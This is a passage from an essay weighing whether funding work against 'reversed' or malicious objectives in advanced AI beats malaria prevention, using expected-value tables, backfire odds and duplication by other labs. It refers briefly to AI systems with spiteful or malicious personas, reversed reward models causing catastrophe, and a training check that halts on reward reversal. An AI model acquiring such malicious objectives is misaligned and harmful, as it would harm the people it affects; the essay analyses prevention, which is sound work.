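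The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) lists AI wellbeing among its recent research topics. But without a reliable way to detect suffering, no experiment can show that a safeguard reduced it. Of the four conditions, the case here is strongest on cost, and only for the cheapest precautions.

### A calculation limited to this century

Suppose a charity spends $400,000 on keeping malicious or reversed objectives out of advanced AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk hoped to raise that amount for its 2026 plans, which also cover other work. On the malaria figures Kosonen uses, the same money could save about 100 lives. If one unit is a harm as bad as one malaria death, malaria prevention resembles option 1, with 100 units of near-certain benefit.

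The remaining assumptions are only illustrative. In the catastrophe, an AI system harms a billion people alive this century by one unit each. Later generations, animals and digital minds do not count. The catastrophe has a probability *p*, and the charity's work removes one part in 1,000 of that probability. The expected benefit in units is

10<sup>9</sup> × *p* × 1/1,000 = 1,000,000*p*

The work does more good than malaria prevention if *p* is above 1 in 10,000. The table also shows the result if the work removes only one part in 10,000.

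| Probability of the catastrophe | Units prevented, if the work removes 1 part in 1,000 | Units prevented, if it removes 1 part in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | 10<sup>−14</sup> | 10<sup>−15</sup> |

A disaster that harmed a billion people would still be far too small to count as an s-risk, so the calculation doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. It does depend on *p*, and the published guesses don't settle whether *p* is high enough for the case to succeed. Kokotajlo's range for a reversed objective runs from 1 in 3,000, which is high enough, to 1 in 300,000, which is too low.

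The assumption that $400,000 removes a thousandth of the risk may be too generous. At the rate in the conservative estimate that Kosonen cites for AI safety spending, $400,000 would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 4 in a billion, which would prevent four units in this example. At a *p* of 1 in 1,000, the first column of results assumes an effect 250 times larger. The area's neglect is a reason to expect more from each dollar, but perhaps not 250 times more.

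(At the same *p*, this project has only a one in a million chance of making the difference, so it would pass Buffon's threshold only as part of a larger group of projects.)

Supporters could still make the case at lower probabilities by counting future victims. With 10<sup>24</sup> of them, the work would beat malaria prevention at any *p* above 10<sup>−19</sup>. But the conclusion would then depend on the size of the future, and better evidence about AI would hardly affect it.

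### Backfire, displacement and duplication

Even a correct estimate of *p* would be of little use if nobody knew whether the work lowers or raises the risk. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concedes that many of its proposals may do more harm than good. Surrogate goals might encourage larger demands, and researchers who study spite have to create spiteful models, which others could copy.

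Suppose the work prevents *G* units if it succeeds and causes *H* units if it backfires, and the probability of a backfire is *q*. The work is worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qH*

If a backfire would do as much harm as success would do good, *q* must be below 1 in 2 for the work to have any expected benefit. If a backfire would be ten times as large, *q* must be below 1 in 11. When the two are equal and *q* is 40%, the work keeps only a fifth of its expected benefit, and in the main example *p* would have to be above 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Larger stakes cannot compensate for ignorance about *q*, because they multiply both the benefit of success and the harm of a backfire.

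The reply is to choose measures with few ways to go wrong. A check that stops training when a reward model's preferences reverse could waste time on false alarms but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. DiGiovanni similarly plans to focus on clear reasoning failures and avoid broad changes to how AI systems bargain, which could have large unintended effects. Narrow measures may also achieve less, so this reply is more persuasive about whether they help than about how much.

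Another objection is that the work may take money and talented people away from better-supported safety research. Malaria prevention would then be too easy a comparison. If another AI safety project could prevent 1,000 units with the same $400,000, the charity's work would need a *p* above 1 in 1,000 to compete. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* replies that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risks. If so, the conflict is smaller, but the project should also be able to win support as ordinary safety research.

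Ordinary research may already cover much of this. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes defining a system's purpose, verifying that it works as specified and assessing the risk of losing control of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the research on emergent misalignment. If there is a 90% chance that others would do the same work in time, the charity makes only a tenth of the difference, and the required *p* again rises to 1 in 1,000.

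People who work on worst cases answer that most safety research tries to prevent failure, while they also ask which failures would be worst. Macé and colleagues ask how far developers could prevent especially bad outcomes even if they failed to give an AI the right intentions. 80,000 Hours agrees that only some of the AI safety work it recommends seems directly relevant to s-risks.

This answer helps more with some proposals than with others. Developers have a commercial reason to catch a reversed reward, since the resulting model would be useless to customers. They have less reason to work on surrogate goals, and Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on them. A donor could therefore make more difference by funding that work, but would have much less evidence that the danger it addresses is real.
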